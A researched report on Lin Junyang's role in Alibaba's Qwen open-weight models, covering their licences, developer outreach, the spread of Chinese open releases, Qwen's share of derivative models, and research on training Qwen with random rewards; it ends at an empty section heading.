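# Lin Junyang, Qwen and the open-model community

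## Lin Junyang and the first open Qwen models, 2019 to 2024

Lin Junyang, who goes by Justin Lin in English, is a Chinese AI researcher. He was technical lead of Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, until he resigned in March 2026. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, develops Qwen in its large cloud-computing business, Alibaba Cloud. It released the first publicly downloadable Qwen model in August 2023. The fourth generation, Qwen2.5, followed in September 2024 in seven sizes, five of them under a licence that lets any company use and modify them freely. Outside developers later built more models on Qwen than on any other open family.

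Lin's posts and talks made him the Qwen team member best known to developers abroad. His role in the decision to make Qwen open is less clear, because published accounts mostly attribute it to his boss, Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

### Weights, derivatives and licences

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. Training sets their values, and a model's size is how many it has. Qwen-7B has about seven billion. A model is open-weight if the company that made it publishes the file, whether or not it also publishes the training data and code. It is proprietary if the company keeps the file and sells access through an app or a paid interface. Many people in the field, including most of the people in this report, say "open source" when they mean open-weight.

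Someone who wants a model for a particular job, such as answering questions about tax law, usually starts with an existing model, called the base model, and trains it further on examples of the job. This is called fine-tuning, and the resulting model is a derivative. Derivatives also include models made by merging two models, compressing one, or attaching an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. Sources differ on which of these they count.

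The Qwen team publishes most model sizes in two versions. The plain version has had only general training on text, while the other, with "Chat" or "Instruct" in its name, has also been trained to follow instructions. On the page for Qwen2.5-7B, the team advises users to train the plain version further instead of chatting with it.

Which Qwen models someone can fine-tune depends on their hardware. According to the Qwen team's guide to its first models, one memory-saving method needs at least 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory for the 1.8B model, 11.5 for the 7B and 61.4 for the 72B. A good gaming card has enough for the 7B, but the 72B needs a data-centre chip.

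Quantized versions of a model store each weight at lower precision, which makes the file smaller and the model easier to run. By the team's measurements, the 72B model took about 145 gigabytes across two data-centre chips at its normal precision and about 49 in a 4-bit version, which fits on one. The team called the loss of quality nearly nil, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 4-bit chat models stayed within about a point and a half of the originals. On a coding test, the 7B chat model fell from 37.2 to 29.9, but the 14B model gained almost two points, so some of that drop is probably noise.

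A licence sets out what a downloader may legally do with the file. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets people use and modify the file, including commercially, without having to ask for permission. Alibaba also wrote its own licences, which restrict commercial use.

Hugging Face is the main international site for publishing and downloading open-weight models. In DeepTech's *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026), Wang Tiezhen, who used to run Hugging Face's Asia-Pacific community work, calls its Hub an AI version of GitHub, the site where programmers share code. He recalled that a few years earlier, "open-sourcing" a model meant uploading the weights to a file-sharing drive and linking to it from a paper. The Hub gave everyone the same way to load a model, although many early uploads still needed unusual software set-up before they would run.

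ModelScope is Alibaba's equivalent of Hugging Face, used mainly in China. Alibaba launched it in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT, with nearly 400 models from its research institute, according to Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. The Qwen team put its models on both sites and recommended ModelScope to people who had trouble connecting to Hugging Face.

### From DAMO Academy to Qwen

According to 投资界's *今年最火90后* (2026), a profile in the Chinese investment press, Lin took an arts degree at the University of International Relations and moved towards computing during a master's at Peking University's School of Foreign Languages. In 2019 he went straight from Peking University to DAMO Academy, the Alibaba research institute that later supplied models to ModelScope. There he worked on language models, and on models that combine text with images, for search and recommendation.

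Most accounts of Lin mention two projects from those years. One was M6, a 2021 model for text and images with a trillion parameters, only a fraction of which were used for any given input. Zhou, who was then also responsible for search on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, later told the Chinese business outlet LatePost, in an interview that Pandaily published in English, that this kind of model had attracted Alibaba because understanding a product means taking in its pictures, description and reviews together. The newsletter Recode China AI describes Lin as a key contributor to M6 in *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026), but credits another researcher, Yang Hongxia, as its architect.

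OFA, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2022, was an attempt to handle many image and text tasks with one model by treating every task as turning one sequence into another. Its code is public, and Lin kept it pinned to his GitHub profile, where he described himself as "core maintainer of the Qwen Team".

Accounts differ on whether Lin took charge of Qwen in 2022 or 2023. The investment-press profile dates it to the end of 2022, when Alibaba gathered its AI teams into a new unit, Tongyi Lab. The timeline in Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) also gives 2022, with Lin reporting to Zhou Jingren. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* gives the same year and adds that Lin took over after the previous head, Zhou Chang, had left.

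That last detail is hard to reconcile with the rest. Caixin Global dates Zhou Chang's move to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 2024, and Recode China AI places his exit in a wave of departures in early 2025. The Qwen2 technical report, from mid-2024, also lists him as an author. Most likely the two men overlapped, with Lin running the Qwen project while Zhou Chang still held a senior technical post. If so, it would be a mistake to credit Lin alone with the technical direction of the 2023 models.

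### The releases, August 2023 to September 2024

Alibaba introduced its first answer to ChatGPT in April 2023, a model named Tongyi Qianwen that Alibaba Cloud (2023) later described as proprietary. The company changed course on 3 August, when it published the weights of Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat on Hugging Face and ModelScope. It was the first Chinese tech giant to do this, according to TechNode's *alibaba open sources two large models with 7 billion parameters* (2023).

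Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023* (2023) let people use, modify and redistribute the models for free and own their modifications. But a company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users had to ask Alibaba for a separate licence, and nobody could use the models or their output to improve any other large language model.

The user threshold affected very few companies. The second restriction mattered more to people who experiment with models. They could fine-tune Qwen and publish the result, because the clause exempted derivatives of Qwen, but they could not use Qwen's answers to train a version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models.

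The team added a 4-bit version in August, fine-tuning instructions in September and a 14B model on 25 September. On 30 November it published its largest model so far, Qwen-72B, and a small one, Qwen-1.8B. Many accounts give the date as December, when the news spread. By the team's own figures, the 72B model beat the 70B version of Llama 2 on every test in its comparison. It had the same licence as the 7B. The 1.8B, the model most people could have run, had a more restrictive research licence that gave businesses the least freedom to use it.

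Qwen1.5, which the Qwen team called a beta of Qwen2, came out in early 2024 with models from 0.5B to 72B parameters. It worked with Hugging Face's standard software, a small change that probably mattered. To load the first Qwen models, users had to let code included in the download run on their computers. Ending that requirement removed a security worry and made it easier to write tools that worked with many different models.

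The Qwen team released four of Qwen2's five sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, a switch that the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Wednesday, 4th September 2024*, dates to 7 June 2024. The four were the 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B models and a 57B model that uses only 14 billion of its parameters at a time. They had neither the earlier user threshold nor the ban on improving other models. The 72B model stayed under the old licence. The team wrote that greater openness could "accelerate the applications and commercial usages of Qwen2", but gave no reason for leaving out the largest model. It also thanked 29 outside projects by name, most of which made tools for fine-tuning, compressing or running models.

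The Qwen team released Qwen2.5 in September 2024. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the team had increased the training text from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The team released the model in seven sizes, with quantized versions of the instruction-following models. It had found that users wanted models with 10 to 30 billion parameters for commercial products and 3 billion for phones, so it added 14B, 32B and 3B models.

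Alibaba Cloud announced that all of the open models were under Apache 2.0 except the 3B and the 72B. The 3B was released under a research licence that did not cover commercial use, which is odd given that the team had just explained how much people wanted that size for mobile apps.

| Release | Date | Sizes under Apache 2.0 | Sizes under Alibaba's own licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | August 2023 | none | 7B |
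| Qwen | September 2023 | none | 14B |
| Qwen | 30 November 2023 | none | 72B; 1.8B (research licence) |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B-A14B | 72B |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 72B; 3B (research licence) |

Alibaba's own licences loosened too. In 2023 Alibaba forbade people to use Qwen to improve a rival model. A new clause in a 2024 Qwen licence, in the copy kept by ScanCode LicenseDB, instead requires developers who distribute a model trained using Qwen or its output to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in that model's documentation.

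Throughout this period, Alibaba kept some models private and sold access to them. In 2023 its paid API ran in-house versions of the Qwen models, and the company gave no details about these versions. In September 2024 the API's flagship models were Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo, which the public could not download.

### Who decided to publish the weights

Zhou Jingren has the strongest documented claim to being the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models, as Pandaily's English version of an April 2025 LatePost interview describes him. He gave two reasons for opening them. He expected models to become a basic input for industry and thought open ones would spread faster. He also expected outside developers, and companies trying the models for free, to send back improvements and feedback. He thought keeping the models closed was the bigger risk because open technology tends at least to catch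 up, and he cited Android as an example.

Zhou was asked what worries Alibaba's senior managers had raised about losing sales. He replied that the interviewers might be hoping for stories of heated discussions, but "actually there weren't any". He said Qwen's release followed naturally from ModelScope.

He said this after Qwen had succeeded, and people tend to remember successful decisions as easy ones. But there is evidence from the time that he was in charge. He was the executive TechNode quoted the day after the first release, on the aim of helping "more developers to reap the benefits of generative AI".

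People closer to the team remember a humbler start. Recode China AI describes Qwen as a side project that began alongside the closed Tongyi Qianwen and broke through from late 2023. A member of Tongyi Lab told LatePost, as translated in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026), that before the boom of 2023 the team had grown in a corner of the company that few people noticed, and had benefited from being left alone. These accounts are consistent with Zhou's if "side project" refers to how much attention and money Qwen received, but not if it means that the team published the weights on its own initiative. The August 2023 licence is in Alibaba Cloud's name and defines "Tongyi Qianwen" to include Qwen, so Qwen was a company product by the day of its first release.

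According to Cheng, former members of Alibaba's model team told the news site 36Kr that large Chinese companies had argued in 2023 over whether to open their models, and that Alibaba's early commitment owed much to the "push and execution" of leaders including Zhou Chang and Lin. This seems hard to reconcile with Zhou Jingren's account, since he recalled no heated discussions, but an argument among engineers may not have reached senior management. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, calls Lin "key to releasing their open weight models from 2024 onwards".

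The upload records also show that Lin was hands-on. His account added the licence label to the Qwen page for the 7B model, created the licence file for Qwen1.5-72B on 31 January 2024 (Qwen, 2024), and made the first entry for Qwen2-72B that May (Qwen, 2024). It is unusual for a technical lead to do his own uploading, which helps explain why developers associated the releases with him. The uploads are not evidence that he chose the licence terms.

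After Lin resigned, insiders also credited the open-source strategy to Zhou Jingren "rather than Lin alone", according to the digest that accompanies Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026). The digest is machine-written and gets the year of Lin's resignation wrong, so its exact wording deserves little weight, but the substance matches LatePost's description of Zhou. On this evidence, Zhou Jingren made the decision in 2023, and Lin and Zhou Chang were among those who argued for it and carried it out.

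There is no such evidence either way for the move to Apache 2.0 in June 2024. In its announcement, the team attributed the change only to "we". The change probably did more than the original release to make Qwen attractive to build on.

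## Lin's work with developers and the spread of Chinese open releases, 2024 to January 2026

Lin was already dealing with developers directly before the team moved to Apache 2.0. In the spring of 2024, before Qwen2 came out, he announced a 110-billion-parameter model in a Hugging Face post that began "Finally, Qwen1.5-110B is out! With weights and demo!" He wrote that the team felt good about the benchmark scores but that "we still need more of your testing and feedback". He also warned users to be careful with the markers that divide a chat into turns, because the base version had not learned them.

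### On Hugging Face and X

In December 2024 Lin's Hugging Face profile listed 19 discussions in which he had been active. Most were software support, in English and Chinese. Users asked why the sample code would not run, how to fine-tune a model on a company's private code, how much memory one version needed compared with the 14B, and why the 72B had a different vocabulary size from the other models. Twelve of the 19 threads dated from around April 2024 and only three from June or later, so he seems to have taken part less as the year went on.

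The bluntest exchange was about CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, a programming model. A user called rombodawg ran it on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, got 73.8%, and accused the team of publishing "fake coding scores". In a second thread, *is 14b coming?*, the same user asked for a larger version, then withdrew the request, saying the team would probably fake those scores too. Someone from the Qwen team, possibly Lin, replied, "we accept challenges but we don't accept such crap without even a discussion." The user then thanked Lin by name and promised to rerun the test with the model's intended chat format. The user later added "Rebuked: this claim proven false" to the original complaint's title.

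In late summer 2024 the Qwen team's GitHub pages disappeared, and a user, xwzy6, asked about it in a thread titled *Have you deleted your GitHub page?* The team answered that GitHub had flagged its account "for unknown reasons", told people where else to find the code, and later reported that the pages were back up. Lin was also active in the thread, which a colleague closed.

Even so, a snapshot of Lin's Hugging Face profile from about the same time shows only 125 followers. Of the 20 most recent items he had liked, 19 were Qwen's own models and demos. His reputation abroad must have come mostly from X, where he used the same username, and from conferences. He gave an invited talk, *Keynote Talk 2* (2025), at a workshop on open science during ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. He ended another talk that year by asking anyone interested in Qwen to email him or "talk to me in X". After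 he resigned, the blogger Vonng called him "Qwen's public voice" and wrote that a project like Qwen needs "a living bridge to global developers" as well as models.

### Why Lin said the team published its models

Lin made his fullest case for open models to developers at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025. In the transcript that accompanies AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen* (2025), he first says that developers tell the team what is wrong, which helps it improve the models, and that this contact encourages the team to build more.

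He then explained why there were so many models. The team had guessed that every size from 0.6B to 235B would have users, and he said this had proved true. Those users needed quantized versions, so the team supplied them in four formats. GGUF is for programs that run models on ordinary computers, GPTQ and AWQ are mainly for graphics cards, and MLX is for Apple machines. The team also tried to release most models under the Apache 2.0 license. "You don't need to ask us", he told the audience. He also let slip that a new coding model was coming, and the team released it in July.

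Zhou Jingren had also made the argument about feedback, but he gave commercial reasons too, which Lin left out, as one might expect from an engineer talking to engineers.

Lin told the story differently on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. In the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he says people often ask him why Qwen is open at all. He answered, "A lot of things came together through chance and circumstance," and then described a series of requests.

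The first was for the 1.8B model, which the team built only to try out ideas cheaply before training the 7B. A junior colleague wanted to publish it. Lin could not see why, since by his own account it was almost unusable. The colleague replied that many master's and PhD students could not afford to experiment on a 7B model, and that more of them would graduate on time if they had a 1.8B. The team published the model for students, which fits its research licence.

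Phone makers then asked for a model of 3 to 4 billion parameters because they found 7B too big and 1.8B too small. Lin called this easy to do. The request may also explain the puzzling research licence on the 3B version of Qwen2.5. If it came from large manufacturers, Alibaba may have preferred to negotiate with them one by one.

In 2023 the Qwen team thought supporting Chinese and English was enough. Then Lin asked some Korean acquaintances why they had not used Qwen to build their own model, Solar, and they told him, "your model doesn't understand any Korean at all". He said he felt hurt, looked into the problem and found it was easy to fix. Friends in Pakistan also kept asking him to add Urdu. Qwen2.5 supported 29 languages and Qwen3 supported 119 languages and dialects, though he said African languages were still missing because the data was hard to collect.

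In his best example, developers reported that when they asked Qwen's image-editing model to remove a person from a photograph, everything else in the picture moved slightly, so the edited image no longer lined up with the original. That makes the result useless for much professional retouching. Lin said the team would never have noticed this by itself, and that fixing it became the main aim of the next version, 2511.

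These are Lin's anecdotes, polished for an audience, and they present users as the main influence on decisions that must also have involved budgets and Alibaba's cloud customers. Still, they are specific, and several match what the team released.

At the same event, the moderator asked for the probability that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years. Lin said 20% and called this "already very optimistic". Recode China AI later reported the figure as less than 20%, but ChinaTalk's translation gives 20%. Lin's main reason was that he thought the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He said American labs spent much of it on research for the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its share just to deliver what it had promised. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful because he thought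 Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to be possible.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, connected this estimate to open models, though Lin did not. Tang warned that the success of Chinese open releases could mislead people into thinking China had overtaken America. He said that most American models were closed and that the gap might even be widening.

Lin talked about safety in the panel discussion, which Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) also translated. He expected future models to act without a human prompt, and said this would make bad behaviour, such as throwing a bomb into a conference venue, a bigger risk than bad content. That worry applies to any agent, whether or not its weights are public. Open weights carry a further risk, because the publisher cannot recall them and anyone can train away the safeguards.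 Lin did not discuss this further risk in the 2025 talk, and it does not appear in the English versions of his AGI-Next remarks.

### How Qwen3 lost its hybrid mode

Qwen3 came out in April 2025 with a "hybrid thinking mode", which Lin called its most important feature. It could answer at once or first work through a problem at length, which helps with mathematics and programming but takes more time and money. Developers had usually needed a separate model for each. Users could also cap the amount of thinking. Lin said that Qwen3's score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from just over 40 with a very small cap to more than 80 with a cap of 32,000 tokens.

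The team dropped the idea within three months. On 21 July 2025, according to the French AI news site ActuIA, Alibaba announced on X that, after discussions with the community and some reflection, it would train thinking and non-thinking models separately to get the best quality from each. That day it released a new, non-thinking version of its largest model. Willison (2025) dates the thinking version to 25 July and the corresponding pair of 30B models to 29 and 30 July.

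In its documentation, the Qwen team attributed the return of separate models to "input from the community and insights from further research". Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#12)*, a review of new open models, also reported that Qwen had talked to the community before making the change. They thought there was a technical reason as well, because the convenience of running a single hybrid model does not justify the added difficulty of training it.

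Lin gave the most detailed explanation after he had left Alibaba, in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, where he wrote that the hard part was the training data. A good quick-answer model should be brief and cheap and follow the required format strictly, while a good thinking model should use more words on hard problems and explore alternatives. Unless a team mixes the examples of both very carefully, he wrote, the result is usually "mediocre in both directions". He conceded that "We did not get everything right". During the revision, the team studied how people used each mode and found that many commercial customers wanted fast, cheap answers for bulk jobs such as labelling and rewriting text. Merging the modes had no obvious benefit for them.

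Users did influence the change. The July announcement referred to the "community", but Lin later described mostly paying customers and patterns of use. Neither he nor the team cited a particular complaint from a developer, whereas Lin did cite one for the image editor. The training problem might well have led the team to separate the modes even without users' influence. Developers probably made it easier for the team to give up a heavily advertised feature so soon after launch.

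### Other Chinese labs open up in 2025

In 2024 Alibaba was unusual among China's largest technology companies for how much it published, but by 2025 others were publishing a lot too. Hugging Face (2026) reported that Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs by eight to nine times. These counts probably overstate the number of new models, since labs tend to upload each size and format separately, but releases clearly increased.

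The companies took different approaches to open releases. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Tencent as first using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, in its consumer products, then stepping up its own releases from May 2025, mainly for images, video and 3D. ByteDance published selected work, including a coding model and a model that operates computer screens, while it concentrated on its chatbot app, Doubao. Baidu's chief executive had publicly argued against open source, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models in many sizes under Apache 2.0. Companies not known for AI research, such as the food-delivery firm Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi, also began to train and publish models.

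Some of these releases were much less open to foreign developers than Qwen's. Tencent's terms for Hunyuan-A13B, a well-reviewed model from the summer of 2025, prohibited anyone from using it or its output in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Lambert and Brand praised the model and later added a note about how bad the licence was.

The startup Moonshot made the most effort to reach foreign developers. Days before it launched Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in July 2025, it used its official X account to message several people who write about AI, some with small followings, and offer them early access. Moonshot also made K2's paid service compatible with software written for Anthropic's models, so developers were soon running K2 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The technical report came out later that month.

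Z.ai's Tang told the AGI-Next audience a story similar to Lin's. After his company released GLM-4.5 as an open model on 28 July 2025, users reported that it could not write a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies. The team concluded that the model's training had been too far removed from real programming, so they collected a large number of programming environments and trained the model in them.

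MiniMax, another startup, had preferred closed models before 2025. At the end of that year, MiniMax and Z.ai both released their most advanced open models. Soon afterwards they announced plans to go public, so they needed to impress investors as well as developers.

Ant Group, which owns the payment app Alipay, comes closest to Lin's approach of having a named employee speak to an English-speaking audience. Richard Bian, who leads product and growth for its Ling models and previously worked for 11 years as a software engineer in the United States, gave a long interview to Nathan Lambert for Interconnects (2025), a newsletter about open models.

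### Did they follow Lin or DeepSeek?

In the days after Lin resigned, Recode China AI described him as the face of Qwen and, by extension, of Chinese open-source AI abroad, and wrote that whatever Alibaba does "sets the tone for other labs". This was a journalist's judgement and did not come from anyone at another lab, and the quoted claim is more about Alibaba than about Lin. The same article says that DeepSeek's releases put pressure on other Chinese labs to stay open.

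Hugging Face also credits DeepSeek, and describes the turning point as January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers, and drew worldwide attention. Much of the evidence for this is also timing, since the number of releases rose sharply after R1 came out. But the timing is stronger evidence for DeepSeek's influence than for Lin's. By the end of 2024, Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models for almost a year and a half, and Lin had been talking to developers in English for much of that time, but Baidu still had nothing on the Hub. Baidu changed course within months of R1. Tencent used DeepSeek's models before it stepped up its own releases, which shows that it was also paying attention to DeepSeek's work.

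Bian told Lambert that Ant's lab began in February 2025, "inspired by the DeepSeek Research Lab", and that the thinking inside the company was "we want to be more like DeepSeek". He said there was scepticism at first, but DeepSeek's success suggested the plan might work. Asked why China had so many open labs, he again put DeepSeek first, as a role model admired for its engineering and its willingness to share its findings. He mentioned Qwen as a peer, saying Alibaba and Ant were "doing the same thing".

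This is one person at one company. But Ant used to be part of Alibaba, so if Qwen's example had persuaded Chinese firms to publish their models, Ant is one of the first places one would expect to hear it.

These factors explain why labs published their weights, but they explain less about how labs promoted them, where the case for Lin's influence is stronger. Lambert and Brand had noticed by February 2025 that Chinese companies were becoming more active on X. By July, three leading Chinese labs had sent Lambert private messages asking him to collaborate or promote their work, while no Western company had done so. Lin had been courting the same kind of people since at least the spring of 2024, so the other labs could have learned from him.

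The labs could also have learned from American companies. Lambert and Brand point out that giving early access to people with an audience was not new in the West. The labs also had a commercial reason to court foreign developers. Interconnects argues that Western companies are unlikely to pay Chinese labs for their services, so open models are the labs' only real way to gain users and influence in the West. Several labs with the same problem could easily have arrived at the same solution. The evidence that they learned these methods from Lin is that he used them earlier, which is weak because the methods are so common.

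Other labs did not routinely copy Qwen's technical choices. A week after Qwen stopped combining thinking and non-thinking modes in one model, Z.ai launched GLM-4.5 with both modes, and DeepSeek later did the same with V3.1.

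## How Qwen became the most common base for other models, September 2024 to February 2026

Developers were building on Qwen's models more than on anyone else's, although other labs rarely copied its designs. Lambert and Brand calculated in *The ATOM Report* (2026) that 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026 started from a Qwen model, up from 1% in January 2024. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

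### What counts as a derivative

Someone who uploads a modified model to the Hub can add a base_model tag that names the model they started from. Lambert and Brand counted these tags, but only where the base model was on their list of about 1,500 prominent language models and the modified model had more than five downloads. They also left out GGUF and MLX copies, because people re-upload small, popular models in these formats so often that counting them would inflate the number of fine-tunes.

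In March 2026, Hugging Face put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 113,000. The figure is over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is counted. Hugging Face also reported that Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined.

An invented example shows how totals can differ this much. Suppose three people upload something made from Qwen2.5-7B in the same week:

| Upload | Downloads | Simple count | Lambert and Brand's rules |
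|---|---|---|---|
| An adapter for answering tax questions | 40 | yes | yes |
| A GGUF copy of the original model | 3,000 | yes | no |
| A fine-tune that nobody downloaded | 0 | yes | no |

The simple count gives three derivatives, and the stricter rules give one. The GGUF copy is the most popular of the three, but it does the same job as the original, so it is evidence that people use Qwen, not that they build new things with it. The third upload might be a student's homework. About half of all models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads, so a simple count includes many models that hardly anyone uses.

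The strict rules can also miss descendants of Qwen. If a fourth person improves the tax adapter and names only the adapter as the base model, the result does not count towards Qwen's share, because the adapter is not on the list of prominent models.

### How Qwen overtook Llama

In late 2023 developers most often built on models from Mistral, a French company whose share of new derivatives peaked at 57% that December. Meta took the lead with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the main choice "as early as June 2024", but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam that got past their filter, and they describe Meta as leading in the second half of the year, so Qwen's lasting lead must have come later. They treat the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 as the turning point. From May 2025 Qwen's share settled at 40% or more.

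The 69% figure covers only the month in which Alibaba released Qwen3.5, so it may overstate Qwen's usual share. Still, Chinese models as a whole made up 70% that month, so DeepSeek and all other Chinese labs together accounted for only about one percentage point.

Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. By March 2026 it had 942 million, about twice Llama's 476 million. The exact date of the crossover is uncertain because Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from August onwards. This change in method probably doesn't explain the much larger gap in March 2026.

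About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Qwen has 44% of that segment. These are also the models that people can afford to fine-tune. Lin had guessed that every size would find users, and this held up well for Qwen2.5. By May 2026, each of its seven sizes was among the ten most downloaded models in its size class. Even the 3B, whose licence ruled out commercial use, had 89 million downloads, more than twice as many as the 14B.

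In May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B still had more downloads than Qwen2.5-7B, 152 million to 134 million. But Meta offered less between 10 and 50 billion parameters, a range that includes the sizes the Qwen team had found businesses wanted. Its two models in that top ten were an 11B model that also takes images and a 13B model from the Llama 2 generation. Meta also released little after Llama 4 in April 2025, and by the start of 2026 it was no longer updating or supporting Llama, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. About a tenth of new derivatives still started from Llama.

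Interconnects attributes the success of Chinese open models mainly to their quality, because they had been the best on most benchmarks for over a year. Its secondary reasons are licences, model sizes, documentation and "developer engagement", which Lin was known for.

Qwen's range of small sizes probably mattered more to its lead in derivatives than Interconnects suggests. Quality does not explain why people chose Qwen over DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V3 put China ahead in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But V3's successor, R1, has 671 billion parameters, far more than most developers can fine-tune.

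### What the download figures leave out

Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Many companies run automated software tests that fetch a small model each time, which inflates the totals for the sizes where Qwen is strongest. But a company that downloads Qwen once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds only one download to the total. Hugging Face's totals also exclude downloads from ModelScope.

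On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models hosted by many companies, DeepSeek handled up to 75.6% of the text that open models processed in June 2025. In January 2026 it handled 31.1% and was still first, just ahead of Xiaomi. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures only for the ten most used open models each month, which understates the use of a family like Qwen, whose use is spread over dozens of models. People who run a small model on their own computer also have no reason to pay OpenRouter for it. Even so, Qwen's lead as a base model does not mean that people use it more than DeepSeek for everyday work.

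Lambert and Brand's data grew out of The ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for more American open models, so they have some reason to stress the Chinese lead. Hugging Face, which has no such reason, also found Qwen far ahead in a separate count.

### What people built

One of the most popular models built on Qwen came from DeepSeek. DeepSeek used a technique called distillation, training smaller models on answers written by R1, and chose Qwen2.5 as the base for several of them. The 32B version had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1. Because it carries DeepSeek's name, models fine-tuned from it probably count as DeepSeek derivatives.

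AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. A version from November 2025 is based on Qwen3-32B. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025), the developers trained it further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. AI Singapore supplied this text, and Alibaba provided technical help. The announcement also stressed Qwen3's wide language coverage, of the kind that Lin's acquaintances in Korea and Pakistan had asked for.

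AI Singapore added Qwen to the models it builds on and has not settled on one supplier, though the press described this as Meta losing a customer, as in TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global (2025), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that an earlier version of SEA-LION used Llama. Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists versions built on Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen and another open model, Apertus, and quotes the programme's head of partnerships, Mark Pereira, as saying that it will extend this approach. A Singapore government page, IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, also lists Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

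A model built on another may inherit features that its makers didn't specifically choose. Alibaba Cloud listed a new way of splitting text into tokens among the upgrades in the Singapore model. Qwen already used that method, so it most likely came with the switch to Qwen as the base.

Qwen is also popular with researchers, who need weights they can alter and models small enough for a university to afford. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "de facto choice" for open research on a method of teaching models to reason, and cites ten studies that relied on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics. The paper also shows why relying on Qwen in this research is risky.

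### Training on random rewards

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a maths problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one and awards 1 or 0. Shao and colleagues used a version called GRPO, in which each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

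Shao and colleagues kept everything else the same and replaced the correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. After 300 training steps, it had improved by the following amounts:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
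| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen's answers at random produced almost three quarters of the improvement in mathematics that came from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama or for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. The team also tried two recently published training methods on several model families, and both worked well on Qwen but often failed on the others.

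The proposed explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before any extra training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers, and much less often when it used only words. Training on bad rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15 points without any extra training, but the same sentence made Llama much worse.

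A coin flip should reward and punish a habit equally often, but it can still strengthen the habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% of its current value in either direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit is 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping doesn't limit its increase. A token at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and can reach either. Over many random updates, this should favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

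Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, the clipping limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable gain without clipping, though accuracy rose or fell by chance in some of their runs. The results vary too much between runs to give either side strong support.

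### Had Qwen seen the test?

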